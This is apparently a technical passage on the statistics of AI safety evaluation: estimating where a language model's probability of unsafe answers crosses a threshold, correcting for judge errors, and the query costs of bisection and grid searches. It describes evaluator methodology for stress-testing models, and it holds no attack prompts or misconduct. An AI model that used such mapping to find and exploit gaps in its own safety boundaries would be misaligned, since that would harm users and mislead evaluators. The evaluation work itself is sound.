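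Evaluators can remove the randomness in a model's answers by making it always pick the most likely next word (deterministic decoding). Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to study how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Each prompt then has one fixed answer, so the probability they estimate depends only on how they draw the prompts. On a map, each prompt at a point would either always fail or never fail, and η would be the share of prompts at that point that fail.

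Deterministic decoding can hide differences between models. With this setting, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B looked equally safe on Angell and colleagues' original requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer was ten percentage points higher for Llama. The setting is also not fully deterministic in practice. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study in which accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

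Asking the judge about the same answer again usually helps little, because most of its errors are consistent. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on how well models use software tools, changing the randomness of one judge's sampling moved its agreement with the reference labels by at most 0.6 percentage points. Replacing its detailed scoring instructions with a single sentence lowered agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points, although the effect differed for another pair of judge and tested model. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that even rewordings meant to preserve the instructions' meaning changed verdicts, and that combining verdicts from several wordings made the results more stable.

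The choice of judge can matter even more. Messing had three judges assess 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score, while repeating the same measurement accounted for less than 0.5%. Random variation matters more at a single point on a map than in the overall score, which averages it over many answers. But an evaluator can reduce that variation with more queries, which would not reduce a judge's consistent errors.

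### How judge errors move the boundary

Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the chance that it calls a safe answer unsafe, and g its false-negative rate, the chance that it calls an unsafe answer safe. Up to now, η has included any errors by the judge. From here on, η is the true unsafe probability, and q is the rate at which the judge says "unsafe". Those verdicts come from unsafe answers that the judge catches and safe answers that it wrongly flags, so

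q = (1 − g)η + f(1 − η) = f + (1 − f − g)η.

With f = 0.05 and g = 0.20, this becomes q = 0.05 + 0.75η, which equals 1/2 when η = 0.6. An evaluator who looks for where half the labels are unsafe will find the line η = 0.6 instead of η = 0.5, and more queries will only locate the wrong line more precisely. The estimated boundary is too high by 0.04 if η rises by 2.5 per unit of authority v, and by 0.10 if η rises by 1 per unit.

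A large jump in η can protect the evaluator from this error. If η jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, the judge's rate jumps from 0.20 to 0.65, so the rate still crosses 1/2 at the right place. But the judge's errors shrink every difference in η by a quarter, so detecting a difference takes about 1.8 times as many labels (1/0.75²).

The direction of the shift depends on the judge. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found that three of its four judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, while the fourth, ChatGPT, did the opposite. For Fanar, one of the three, misses outnumbered false alarms by as much as twenty to one. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked a judge's verdicts on 500 answers and found 43 false positives and 3 false negatives. In all 43 false positives, the answer began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly. The same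 judge would probably flag most of these answers again on a second run.

### What a measured f and g can repair

An evaluator can estimate f and g by having people label a sample of answers and comparing their labels with the judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then recover the true rate with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

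η = (q − f)/(1 − f − g).

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the judge's rate uncorrected and instead moves the threshold from τ to f + (1 − f − g)τ. For τ = 1/2 and the same error rates, the new threshold is 0.425. A search for the boundary q = 0.425 will find the line where η = 1/2.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of f and g. Both papers' error formulas contain terms that shrink with more human labels but not with more queries. If people label 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers, the uncertainty in f and g alone leaves the corrected rate at η = 1/2 uncertain by about ±0.06 (a 95% interval), even with unlimited queries. With a slope of 2.5, the height of the boundary is then uncertain by about ±0.024.

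Lee and colleagues also show that the correction still works when the share of unsafe answers differs between the answers under test and the human-labelled sample, a case where some other corrections fail. This matters for a map because the share changes from point to point. However, the correction requires f and g to be the same at every point.

The judge's error rates, f and g, may well vary across the map. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. Suppose that g is 0.20 everywhere, but f rises from 0.05 for plain requests, on the left of the map, to 0.20 for highly indirect ones, on the right. The judge's rate then reaches 1/2 where the true rate η is 0.6 on the left and 0.5 on the right, so a level boundary will look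 tilted. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for separate error rates in different groups of answers, but this requires human labels for each group.

Error rates also depend on which answers people check. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a human on 200 answers. The judge caught 76.0% of the answers that the human called failures, and the human agreed with 81.1% of the judge's failure verdicts. From their counts, f was about 0.16 and g about 0.24. But in their main experiment the judge flagged only 0.63% of answers from one model, Gemma 3n E4B, so f must have been far below 0.16 there. The 200 answers must have included a much larger share of difficult cases.

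*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) deliberately tested judges on difficult cases. It collected 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged during attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and people rated 5,205 of them harmless. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. These were older models, and the test left out the plain refusals that judges find easy, so it overstates their error rate on ordinary answers. But queries near a boundary probably produce more of these ambiguous answers than queries elsewhere, so an evaluator should take the human-labelled sample from near the boundary.

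The judges in that test also shared many errors, and on some kinds of request they were almost unanimously wrong. A panel makes the result depend less on the choice of judge, but it can't replace human labels.

### Thresholds below one half

A threshold of 1/2 suits an evaluator who considers the two possible mistakes equally bad. Suppose that an unsafe answer at a point marked safe costs L, and that blocking a safe answer at a point marked unsafe costs C. Marking the point unsafe is then the better choice when ηL is greater than (1 − η)C, which means

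η > C/(C + L).

If an unsafe answer is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, the threshold for η, the probability that the model answers an input unsafely, is 0.01. Users can also retry the same input, and at η = 0.01 someone who makes 69 independent attempts has an even chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

A judge with f = 0.05 makes this threshold very hard to detect. At a point where η = 0.01, the judge flags 5.75% of answers, compared with 5% where every answer is safe. Telling these rates apart takes about 5,500 queries at a single point, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The budget of 15,000 queries would cover fewer than three points. With a perfect judge, about 160 queries would give the same chance of detection.

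Knowing f helps only if the evaluator knows it precisely. To estimate f to within 0.0075, the gap between the two rates, people would have to check about 3,200 safe answers. It is better for people to check every answer that the judge flags. If all 15,000 answers were safe, the judge would flag only about 750. Checking the flagged answers removes nearly all the false positives and leaves q = 0.8η, so the evaluator can look for q = 0.008.

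Developers who run judges on live products face the same problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes 21 judges at the education company MagicSchool, reports that when real failures are rare, a false-positive rate of 1% is enough for false alarms to outnumber them. For critical cases, the company uses a panel and stops as soon as one judge passes an answer, which keeps the cost low. An answer therefore counts as a failure only if every judge fails it. This reduces false alarms, but less than it would if the judges' errors were independent.

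### Grouped labels and hidden failures

Evaluators can apply methods built for a threshold of 1/2 to lower thresholds by grouping queries. They send m queries at a point and label the group unsafe if any of the answers is unsafe. With a perfect judge, the chance of an unsafe label is

1 − (1 − η)^m.

For m = 69, this probability equals 1/2 when η = 0.01. A method designed to find where labels are unsafe half the time will then find the 1% boundary with no other change. But each label now takes 69 queries, so 15,000 queries yield about 217 labels. At ten labels per vertical line, this covers 21 lines instead of 1,500.

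Grouping also raises the false positive rate. With f = 0.05 and unchecked flags, a group of 69 safe answers has a 97% chance of being labelled unsafe. At η = 0.01 the chance is 98%, so the labels are almost useless for telling the two cases apart.

Any count of "prompts that failed at least once" uses grouped labels. Broadwater and Broadwater, for example, compare five answers per prompt with a separate run of 150. Calling a prompt unsafe if any of five answers fails puts the threshold at a failure rate of about 13% per answer. With 150 answers, the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

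A prompt that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of producing no failures in five answers. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in Qwen 2.5 7B's short run, 790 failed at least once in the long run. For Gemma 3n E4B, 214 of 5,610 did. Conversely, eight of the 84 prompts that failed in Gemma's short run had no failures in the long run, so one unsafe answer is weak evidence that a prompt fails often.

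Hidden failures were easier to find among prompts similar to known failures. When Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the apparently safe prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, the top tenth contained 2.40 times the average share of hidden failures for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma. Their trained model did only slightly better, at 2.54 and 1.87 times.

Some of the hidden failures are probably the judge's mistakes. A false-positive rate of 0.12% would flag about 16% of perfectly safe prompts at least once in 150 answers. Broadwater and Broadwater found the same share for Qwen. The human check suggests most flags were correct, but real failures come mainly from prompts that fail often, so false flags probably make up a larger share of the hidden failures than of all flags.

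### Testing against the threshold directly

An evaluator can count the unsafe answers in a group and calculate a confidence bound for η, instead of reducing the group to one label. The usual formula, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when failures are rare. If no answer is unsafe, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if η were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that intervals from this formula are badly wrong for small samples and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

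For rare failures, Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds, which include every value of η that would make the observed count reasonably likely. By the same arithmetic as Kaur's, 299 safe answers in a row put the 95% upper bound just under 1%. When plain repeated sampling, the method of Angell and colleagues, finds ten harmful answers in 10,000, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower bound is zero when no harmful answers appear. A run of safe answers can therefore show that η is low, but it cannot show that failures are possible.

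At 299 queries per point, the budget of 15,000 can certify at most 50 points as below 1%. Grouping gives 217 labels, but they are much less reliable. A group of 69 gets an unsafe label 29% of the time at η = 0.005 and a safe label 25% of the time at η = 0.02. The test with 299 answers also often fails points that are safe enough. At η = 0.005, only 22% would pass.

Counting unsafe answers uses the same queries more efficiently than grouping, which gives the same label to a group with one unsafe answer and a group with five. Near a threshold of 1%, grouping 69 answers loses about 30% of their information. Counting also lets the evaluator stop early at clearly unsafe points. At η = 0.1, the second unsafe answer arrives after 20 queries on average, and two in the first 20 would be very unlikely at η = 0.01. An evaluator who checks after every answer needs bounds designed for repeated checking,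 because ordinary bounds give too many false alarms. Grouping makes existing theory easier to apply, but counting is usually better for an evaluator with a small budget.

### Why κ = 2 is the likely case

Noisy coordinates turn a jump in η (κ = 1) into the steady slope (κ = 2) that Castro and Nowak expect in practice. Suppose, for example, that the model's behaviour depends on a prompt's true level of authority, that η jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at v = 0.6, and that the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Prompts that score 0.6 are then a mixture of prompts whose true levels are below and above the jump, and η at that score is 0.5. Near that score, the slope of η is the size of the jump times the height of the error distribution at zero, or 0.6 × 8 = 4.8.

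At a coarser scale, the change still looks like a jump. At a score of 0.7, η is already 0.79. An evaluator can therefore narrow the search quickly at first. The answers become hard to tell apart only once the search interval is about as wide as the scorer's errors.

Deterministic decoding doesn't restore the jump, because prompts with the same score still switch at different levels of authority. There would be a jump only if the scorer made no errors and every prompt switched at the same level. The judge's errors don't change κ either, because they multiply the slope by 1 − f − g without making it zero.

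At low thresholds, the slope can be much gentler even if κ is still 2. Suppose η jumps from 0 to 1 at v = 0.6 and the scorer makes the same errors as before. The measured η reaches 1% at a score of about 0.48, where its slope is a fifteenth of what it is where the measured η is 50%. The position of the 1% boundary depends mostly on the scorer's largest errors, so an evaluator who wants to map it needs a more accurate scorer than one who wants to map the 50% boundary.

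Mixing subjects can make the crossing flatter than κ = 2. If half the requests become unsafe at v = 0.3 and the other half at v = 0.7, η is 1/2 everywhere in between, so there is no single crossing to find, however many queries are used. Heverin found that refusals depend much more on the subject of a request than on its wording, so plateaus like this are plausible. Mapping each subject separately would avoid them.

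## Locating one crossing point with noisy answers

Fixing every coordinate except one reduces the map to a line. In the running example, the evaluator holds indirection at u = 0.5, varies only the authority v, and looks for the level at which η crosses 1/2. The estimate should lie within ε of the true crossing with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose for now that η crosses 1/2 only once, from below to above as authority increases.

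### Repeating each query

Plain bisection cannot recover from a wrong label, so the obvious fix is to query each midpoint several times and follow the majority. If labels are wrong 10% of the time everywhere on the line, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. Querying four midpoints five times each takes 20 queries and locates the crossing to within about 0.03, with a 3% risk of following a wrong majority at some step.

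This works because η jumps at the crossing (κ = 1). With κ = 2, the number of answers needed depends on where the midpoint falls. Suppose η has a slope of 0.8 and crosses 1/2 at v = 0.501. At the first midpoint, 0.5, η is 0.4992, and distinguishing that from 1/2 takes about 1.5 million answers. An evaluator who insists on certainty before moving on would use the whole budget there. The midpoint is already an excellent estimate of the crossing, but the evaluator cannot tell this from the answers at that point alone.

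### Three points instead of one

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, avoid the trap by querying three points at once. Locatelli and colleagues simplified their search. On an interval from L to R, it goes as follows:

1. Send one query to each of the three points that divide the interval into quarters: U at one quarter, M in the middle and V at three quarters.
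2. Update the share of unsafe answers at each point. Call a point's label certain once this share differs from 1/2 by at least 2√(ln(t/δₖ)/(2t)). Here t is the number of answers so far at each point, and δₖ = δ/(K·2ᵏ) is the part of δ set aside for the k-th of K halvings.
3. If M is certainly unsafe, keep the interval from L to M. If M is certainly safe, keep M to R. If U is certainly safe and V certainly unsafe, keep U to V. Otherwise, return to step 1.

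Each of these outcomes halves the interval. The counts then restart for the new interval, and the search ends when the midpoint must lie within ε of the crossing.

The outer points matter when M falls close to the crossing. Neighbouring points are a quarter of the interval apart, so at most one of the three can be within an eighth of the interval of the crossing. If that point is M, U and V are further away on opposite sides of the crossing, so their labels become clear. If it is U or V, the label of M becomes clear. In the example with a crossing at 0.501, η is about 0.3 at U and 0.7 at V. With ε = δ = 0.05, about 580 answers at each point are enough to move on.

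None of the steps uses κ or c. The evaluator keeps querying until the counts are clear, which takes few answers where η is steep and many where it is flat. The same margin works for thresholds other than 1/2, so an evaluator who has measured the judge's error rates can compare the shares with a corrected threshold such as 0.425.

The original version by Yan and colleagues keeps three quarters of the interval at each step instead of half. It drops the lowest quarter once U is certainly safe, or the highest once V is certainly unsafe. It therefore takes more steps, but each step needs a clear result at only one of the two outer points. It also lets the judge decline to give a verdict. If the judge declines more often near the crossing, the share of missing verdicts helps to locate it. In one comparison in the paper, using a judge who sometimes declined but never erred reduced the number of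 queries needed from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. This would help less with prompts, because much of the uncertainty there comes from the tested model rather than the judge.

### A search worked by hand

On the earlier line, η rises linearly from 0 at v = 0.4 to 1 at v = 0.8 and crosses 1/2 at v = 0.6. Setting ε = δ = 0.05 requires four halvings. In this example, the evaluator checks the counts after every ten answers at each point. The table gives invented counts for the first three halvings.

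| Interval | U, M, V | Answers at each point | Unsafe answers at U, M, V | Margin | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 140 | 0, 35, 123 | 0.378 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.375, 0.5, 0.625 | 370 | 0, 92, 208 | 0.251 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5625, 0.625, 0.6875 | 3,300 | 1,339, 1,856, 2,372 | 0.094 | 0.5625 to 0.6875 |

In the first row, a quarter of the answers at M were unsafe. That share differs from 1/2 by 0.25, which is less than the margin, although most people would call the point safe after 140 answers. The answers at the outer points determine the result first. In the second row, V is too close to the crossing to help, so the answers at M determine the result. In the third, M is the closest of the three points to the crossing, and the outer points again determine the result.

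These three halvings take 11,430 queries and leave an estimate of 0.625, which the search guarantees only to within 0.0625. The fourth halving would take almost 25,000 more, because its middle point is again 0.625, where η is 0.56. Reusing the 3,300 answers already collected there would save part of this. The budget of 15,000 queries, meant for a whole map, therefore does not cover four halvings on a single line.

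### What the search costs

Detecting that η, the probability of an unsafe answer, differs from 1/2 by h takes on the order of 1/h² answers. When η is near 1/2, the share of unsafe answers among t answers typically differs from η by about 1/(2√t), and this error must be well below h.

On an interval of length ℓ, the search can always rely on points at least ℓ/8 from the crossing, where the gap is at least c(ℓ/8)^(κ−1). One halving therefore takes, up to a logarithmic factor, about

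1/h² = (8/ℓ)^(2(κ−1)) / c²

answers per point. With κ = 1, the length ℓ drops out. Every halving then costs about the same, and the total grows only with the number of halvings, which is logarithmic in 1/ε. With κ > 1, this bound grows by a factor of 2^(2(κ−1)) from one halving to the next. The last few halvings dominate, at lengths close to ε, and the total is of order ε^(−2(κ−1)), again up to logarithms. For κ = 2, ten times the precision costs a hundred times as many queries. For κ = 3, it costs ten thousand times as many.

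No search method can improve on that power of ε. Castro and Nowak prove this in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* by comparing two candidate lines. The unsafe probability crosses 1/2 at v = 0 on one line and at v = r on the other, where r is small, and the two probabilities differ as little as κ allows. The difference is at most of order r^(κ−1) at any point, so each query yields information of order r^(2(κ−1)) at most, even if the evaluator knows both candidates and always queries the most informative point. With far fewer than r^(−2(κ−1)) queries, the evaluator cannot reliably tell the two lines apart, and any estimate of the crossing point is off by at least r/2 on one of them.

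Read the other way round, n queries leave a worst-case distance of order n^(−1/(2κ−2)). Excess risk grows as the κ-th power of that distance. The lowest worst-case excess risk is therefore of order

n^(−κ/(2κ−2)).

By the same argument, passive querying does worse because only a fraction r of evenly spread queries falls between the two candidates, which reduces the exponent to κ/(2κ−1). Both exponents approach 1/2 as κ grows, so active querying has almost no advantage on a very flat crossing.

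Castro and Nowak also ran a thousand simulations on a line with κ = 2. Their active method followed the predicted 1/n rate and beat passive querying at every budget they plotted, up to about a thousand queries. This is some evidence that constant factors need not cancel the advantage at small budgets. However, their method used information about the noise that the three-point search does not use.

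### Why 6,600 queries on paper is fewer in practice

For κ = 1, Locatelli and colleagues prove that the three-point search needs at most

64 · (ln(1/δ) + ln(1/ε)) · (ln(1/c)/c²) · ln(1/ε)

queries. Let c = 0.4, so that η is at most 0.1 below the crossing and at least 0.9 above it, and let ε = δ = 0.05. The bound is then 64 × 5.99 × 5.73 × 3.00, or about 6,600 queries for one line. At that price, the budget of 15,000 would pay for two lines.

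A typical run would use about a quarter of the 6,600 queries in the proven bound. If the observed shares of unsafe answers are close to 0.1 and 0.9, the search can halve the interval as soon as the margin falls to 0.4. This takes 124, 134, 143 and 153 answers per point in the four halvings, or about 1,660 queries for three points. The proof must also cover unlucky runs, in which the shares are as close to 1/2 as the confidence intervals allow. Solving the stopping rule for that case gives about 4,000 queries, and the inequalities used to shorten the algebra raise the bound to 6,600.

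Proofs in this field often greatly overstate the number of queries a search needs. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, examined two older searches whose proofs contain the constants 4,000 and 476,909. After tuning both, they estimated the actual constants at about 31 and 2,000. Graf and Thuot (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback*, attribute the large constant in their own bound to the proof, because it did not appear in their simulations.

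Even 1,660 queries is a lot for labels this clear, since five answers at each of four midpoints would be enough. Part of the difference comes from not knowing c, because the stopping rule has to be reliable when η is 0.51 as well as when it is 0.9. But the rule is also crude. If every answer at M were unsafe, the search would still need 76 in a row before the first halving, whereas a sequential test designed for yes-or-no labels could accept the same label after about a dozen. An evaluator using the three-point search should replace its margin but keep the rest of its structure.

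### Cheaper searches that need more information

An older method makes much better use of each answer if the evaluator knows how noisy the answers are. Probabilistic bisection, which Horstein proposed in 1963, starts by treating every position on the line as equally likely to be the crossing. The evaluator queries the median of this distribution. An unsafe answer multiplies the probability of every position below the query by 1 + 2c and of every position above it by 1 − 2c; a safe answer does the reverse. With c = 0.4, the factors are 1.8 and 0.2. A wrong answer therefore makes the true position less likely without ruling it out, and later answers can raise its probability again.

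Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974) made the method possible to analyse by restricting the queries to a grid. Castro and Nowak quote an upper bound on the chance of missing the crossing after n queries. For c = 0.4 and an interval of length 0.1, the bound is 10 × 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 24 queries. Gretta and Price give a formula for the average number of queries with the same method, which comes to about 20.

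Both figures assume κ = 1 and a known c. An evaluator who sets c too high will shift probability too quickly and may become confident in the wrong location. When κ > 1, the proofs also require knowing κ, which determines the grid spacing and the size of each update. Another difficulty arises if a grid point falls almost exactly on the crossing. Castro and Nowak avoid this by running the search on three slightly shifted grids, with a third of the budget each, and accepting a location on which two of the searches agree. They call this wasteful and report that the basic method works very well in practice without it. In their earlier work, a finer grid did no harm, but the wrong update size could slow the fall in error.

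An evaluator who knows neither c nor κ can follow Gretta and Price and look for any position where the probability is within a chosen tolerance of the threshold, instead of the exact crossing. The search can then turn either way at a midpoint close to the crossing, because that midpoint is itself an acceptable position and remains as an endpoint of the interval. This means the evaluator can simply repeat the query at each midpoint and follow the majority answer. On the line worked by hand, with a tolerance of 0.1, taking 141 answers at each of six midpoints (846 queries in total) leads to a position within 0.05 of the crossing with a probability of at least 95%. The three-point search would need over 36,000 queries to finish its fourth halving.

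This saving requires that η never fall as v rises, and the tolerance translates into a distance only if the evaluator knows roughly how steep η is. Where η is flat, the search may stop far from the crossing, at a point where η is still close to 1/2. That is acceptable for predicting verdicts, but not for promising that everything below a certain level is safe. Gretta and Price also designed a more efficient algorithm for the same goal, which beat simple repetition in their simulations with a tolerance of 0.1 on lines with at least 1,000 positions. A scorer with errors of about 0.05 can distinguish far fewer than 1,000 levels of authority, so simple repetition is a sensible default for prompts.

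### Lines that cross the boundary more than once

All of these searches can fail without warning if the line has several crossings, as lines on GPT-OSS-20B's map appear to. Suppose η is 0.9 for v between 0.27 and 0.35 and again above 0.65, and 0.1 everywhere else. The three-point search begins at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, finds the first two safe and the third unsafe, and moves up the line. It never queries the lower unsafe interval, so every answer fits a single crossing, and it returns a value close to 0.65. The evaluator would declare v = 0.3 safe, though 90% of answers there are unsafe. If the lower interval had covered 0.5 instead, the search would have moved down and returned that interval's lower edge.

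Two checks that need few queries catch some of these errors. The first is to query both ends of the line to test whether the lower end is safe and the upper end unsafe, as the search assumes. If the whole line is safe, the search moves to the top and wrongly reports a crossing there. The second is to query just below and just above the estimate. Graf and Thuot build this into their method because several small jumps can add up to a large difference between the ends of an interval, and bisection may then not converge to any of them. A clear difference confirms that η changes near the estimate, but not whether it also changes elsewhere.

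Finding other crossings requires queries across the whole line. In the example, twelve points spaced 0.08 apart, with five answers each, would expose the pocket more than 99% of the time for 60 queries. The evaluator can recheck any surprising label and then run a separate search between each pair of neighbouring points with different labels. Graf and Thuot do this systematically, on lines where the measured quantity is constant between jumps. They sample grids of increasing fineness and flag neighbouring points whose averages clearly differ. For a pocket of width s and a jump of size Δ, the cost is of order

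1/(sΔ²),

up to logarithms, and they prove a matching lower bound for any method that must find every jump. The pocket could be in any of about 1/s places, and checking each one takes about 1/Δ² answers. Active querying does not help at this stage, because no earlier answer gives a reason to look in one place before another.

Ruling out a narrow pocket with a modest rise in η therefore takes a very large number of queries. For a pocket 0.01 wide in which η rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the evaluator needs about 141 answers at each of 99 points. That is almost 14,000 queries on one line, nearly the whole budget.

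## From crossing points to a whole boundary: the best possible rates

The crossing on one vertical line is a single point of the boundary. To draw the rest, an evaluator needs crossings on many lines and a rule for filling the spaces between them. Using more lines narrows the spaces but leaves fewer queries for each line, which makes each crossing less precise. Castro and Nowak found the best compromise for boundary fragments when the evaluator knows the smoothness α and the noise exponent κ. They proved that no other method can beat it by more than a logarithmic factor.

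### A grid of line searches

Castro and Nowak's method follows earlier work by Korostelev on locating edges in images. The evaluator lays an even grid over the first d − 1 coordinates and runs a line search along the last coordinate at every grid point. In the running example, the grid covers only the indirection u, so the lines form a row across the map, and each search looks for the authority level v at which its line crosses the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With three coordinates, the lines form a square array. In general, M positions per grid coordinate give M^(d−1) lines.

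The rule for filling the spaces between crossings depends on α. For α up to 1, the estimated boundary stays at the height of each crossing across the cell around it, forming a staircase. For α between 1 and 2, the evaluator joins neighbouring crossings with straight segments, which follow a gently bending boundary much more closely than a staircase. For larger α, the evaluator fits a polynomial through a group of neighbouring crossings, with degree k equal to the largest whole number below α.

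A curved fit can magnify errors in the crossings. Castro and Nowak show that an error in one crossing grows by a factor of at most k^((d−1)k) elsewhere in its cell. For straight segments (k = 1) this limit is 1. For parabolas (k = 2) it is 4 with two coordinates and about 262,000 with ten. The bound is pessimistic, and it doesn't depend on n, so it doesn't affect the rate. Still, an evaluator working with many coordinates has good reason to keep the fit simple, even if the boundary is very smooth.

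### Dividing the budget

Suppose the grid cells have sides of length r. Even if every crossing is exact, the boundary can drift from the fit by an amount of order r^α inside a cell. Searching the lines much more precisely than r^α would waste queries, because the drift would remain. Searching them much less precisely would waste the fine grid. Each search should therefore aim for a precision of about r^α, which costs about (r^α)^(−2(κ−1)) queries by the result for a single line. There are about r^(−(d−1)) lines, so the total is

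n = r^(−(d−1)) · r^(−2α(κ−1)) = r^(−(2α(κ−1)+d−1)).

Solving for r and raising it to the power α gives the largest vertical error of the estimated boundary:

n^(−α/(2α(κ−1)+d−1)),

up to constants and logarithms.

The smoother the boundary (the larger α is), the fewer lines the evaluator should search and the more queries each line should get. With α = 1, κ = 2 and 15,000 queries on the example map, r is about 0.04. The evaluator should search 25 lines with 600 queries each and can expect an error near 0.04. If α = 2, seven lines with about 2,100 queries each are enough, and the error falls to about 0.02. If α = 1/2, the best plan is 122 lines with 122 queries each, and the error rises to 0.09.

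Constants push the largest vertical error above 0.04. Suppose that on every line η never falls as v rises, and that it crosses the boundary with a slope of 2.5, as in the earlier worked example. The evaluator searches ten lines by simple repetition, with 250 answers at each of six midpoints, which uses all 15,000 queries. With a probability of at least 95%, all ten estimated crossings are then within 0.05 of the true ones. If λ = 1, the boundary can move by up to another 0.05 between a line and the edge of its strip, so the largest vertical error is about 0.1.

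A steeper boundary needs narrower cells, but it increases the error only moderately. In Locatelli and colleagues' bound, the error grows as λ to the power (d−1)/(2α(κ−1)+d−1). For α = 1 and κ = 2 on the example map, this is the cube root of λ, so a boundary eight times as steep doubles the error. The evaluator must know λ to choose the cells.

### Why no choice of queries does better

To show that the grid method is close to optimal, Castro and Nowak construct a family of boundaries that are hard to tell apart. They start with a flat boundary and divide it into m^(d−1) cells. In each cell they either leave the boundary flat or add a bump with height of order m^(−α), the largest order the smoothness condition allows. An evaluator who knows this construction still has to find out which cells contain bumps.

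A bump changes η only slightly, by at most an amount of order m^(−α(κ−1)), and only in its own cell. Checking one cell therefore takes about m^(2α(κ−1)) queries, and these queries give no information about any other cell. Checking all of them takes about

m^(d−1) · m^(2α(κ−1)) = m^(2α(κ−1)+d−1)

queries, the same product as in the grid method with r = 1/m. On the example map, 25 bumps with a height of 0.04 need about 600 queries each, which uses up the 15,000. With a much smaller budget, the evaluator can spread the queries thinly and be unsure about every cell, or concentrate them and leave many cells unchecked. Either way, the estimate will be wrong about a fixed share of the bumps on some boundary in the family.

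The formal proof has to rule out every possible strategy, including those that choose each query in light of all earlier answers. Castro and Nowak select at least 2^(m^(d−1)/8) of the boundaries, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of the cells. They then limit the information that n queries can provide by n times the most that any single query could provide. If this total is small compared with the logarithm of the number of boundaries, no strategy can reliably identify the right one. (The conference version of the paper stated one auxiliary theorem too generally, which Castro and Nowak's *Errata for paper "Minimax Bounds for Active Learning"* corrects without any change to the conclusions.)

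A passive evaluator has more difficulty finding the same bumps because, as on a single line, it spreads its queries evenly. Only a fraction of order m^(−α) land at the height of a bump, and the rest are wasted. This adds α to the denominator of the exponent, so the boundary error falls as n^(−α/(α(2κ−1)+d−1)). With 15,000 queries, α = 1 and κ = 2, the passive error on the example map is about 0.09, compared with 0.04 for the active evaluator.

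### Excess risk with more coordinates

The smoothness and the number of coordinates affect these rates only through the ratio

ρ = (d − 1)/α,

which measures the complexity of the boundary. A boundary with α = 1/2 in two dimensions is as hard to locate as one with α = 1 in three, since ρ = 2 for both. When inputs are spread evenly, excess risk is of the order of the κ-th power of the vertical error, so it falls as

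n^(−κ/(2κ+ρ−2)) for the best active method, and

n^(−κ/(2κ+ρ−1)) for the best passive method.

The active rate again leaves out a logarithmic factor, and Castro and Nowak do not know whether that factor can be avoided in general. The passive rate comes from Tsybakov's *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning* (2004). He proved for every ρ that no passive method can beat this rate, and gave a method that reaches it when ρ is below 1 (with two coordinates, when α is above 1). Castro and Nowak add that suitable passive methods also reach it for boundary fragments.

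The two exponents differ by 1 in the denominator, and this difference matters less as ρ grows. An active evaluator needs n^(1−1/(2κ+ρ−1)) queries to reach the same excess risk as a passive one with n queries. For α = 1 and κ = 2, matching a million passive queries takes about 32,000 active queries in two dimensions, a reduction by a factor of 32. In ten dimensions it takes 316,000, a reduction by a factor of only three.

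The table shows how the three quantities interact. Its figures come from the rates without constants or logarithmic factors, so they are better for comparing rows than for planning a test.

| Coordinates d | Smoothness α | Noise exponent κ | Boundary error, 15,000 active queries | Active queries for a boundary error of 0.1 | Active queries that match a million passive ones in excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
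| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.00007 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.04 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 320 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.09 | 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 million | 139,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 1 billion | 251,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 100 billion | 316,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.23 | 3.2 million | 158,000 |

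In two dimensions, the noise exponent makes the largest difference. A jump (κ = 1) lets the evaluator locate the boundary almost perfectly, while a flat crossing (κ = 3) leaves an error of 0.15. In ten dimensions, even a jump doesn't help much because there are too many lines to search, although each crossing takes few queries to locate. A grid with three positions for each of nine coordinates has 19,683 lines, which is more than the number of queries in the budget. A grid with two positions per coordinate has 512 lines, with 29 queries for each.

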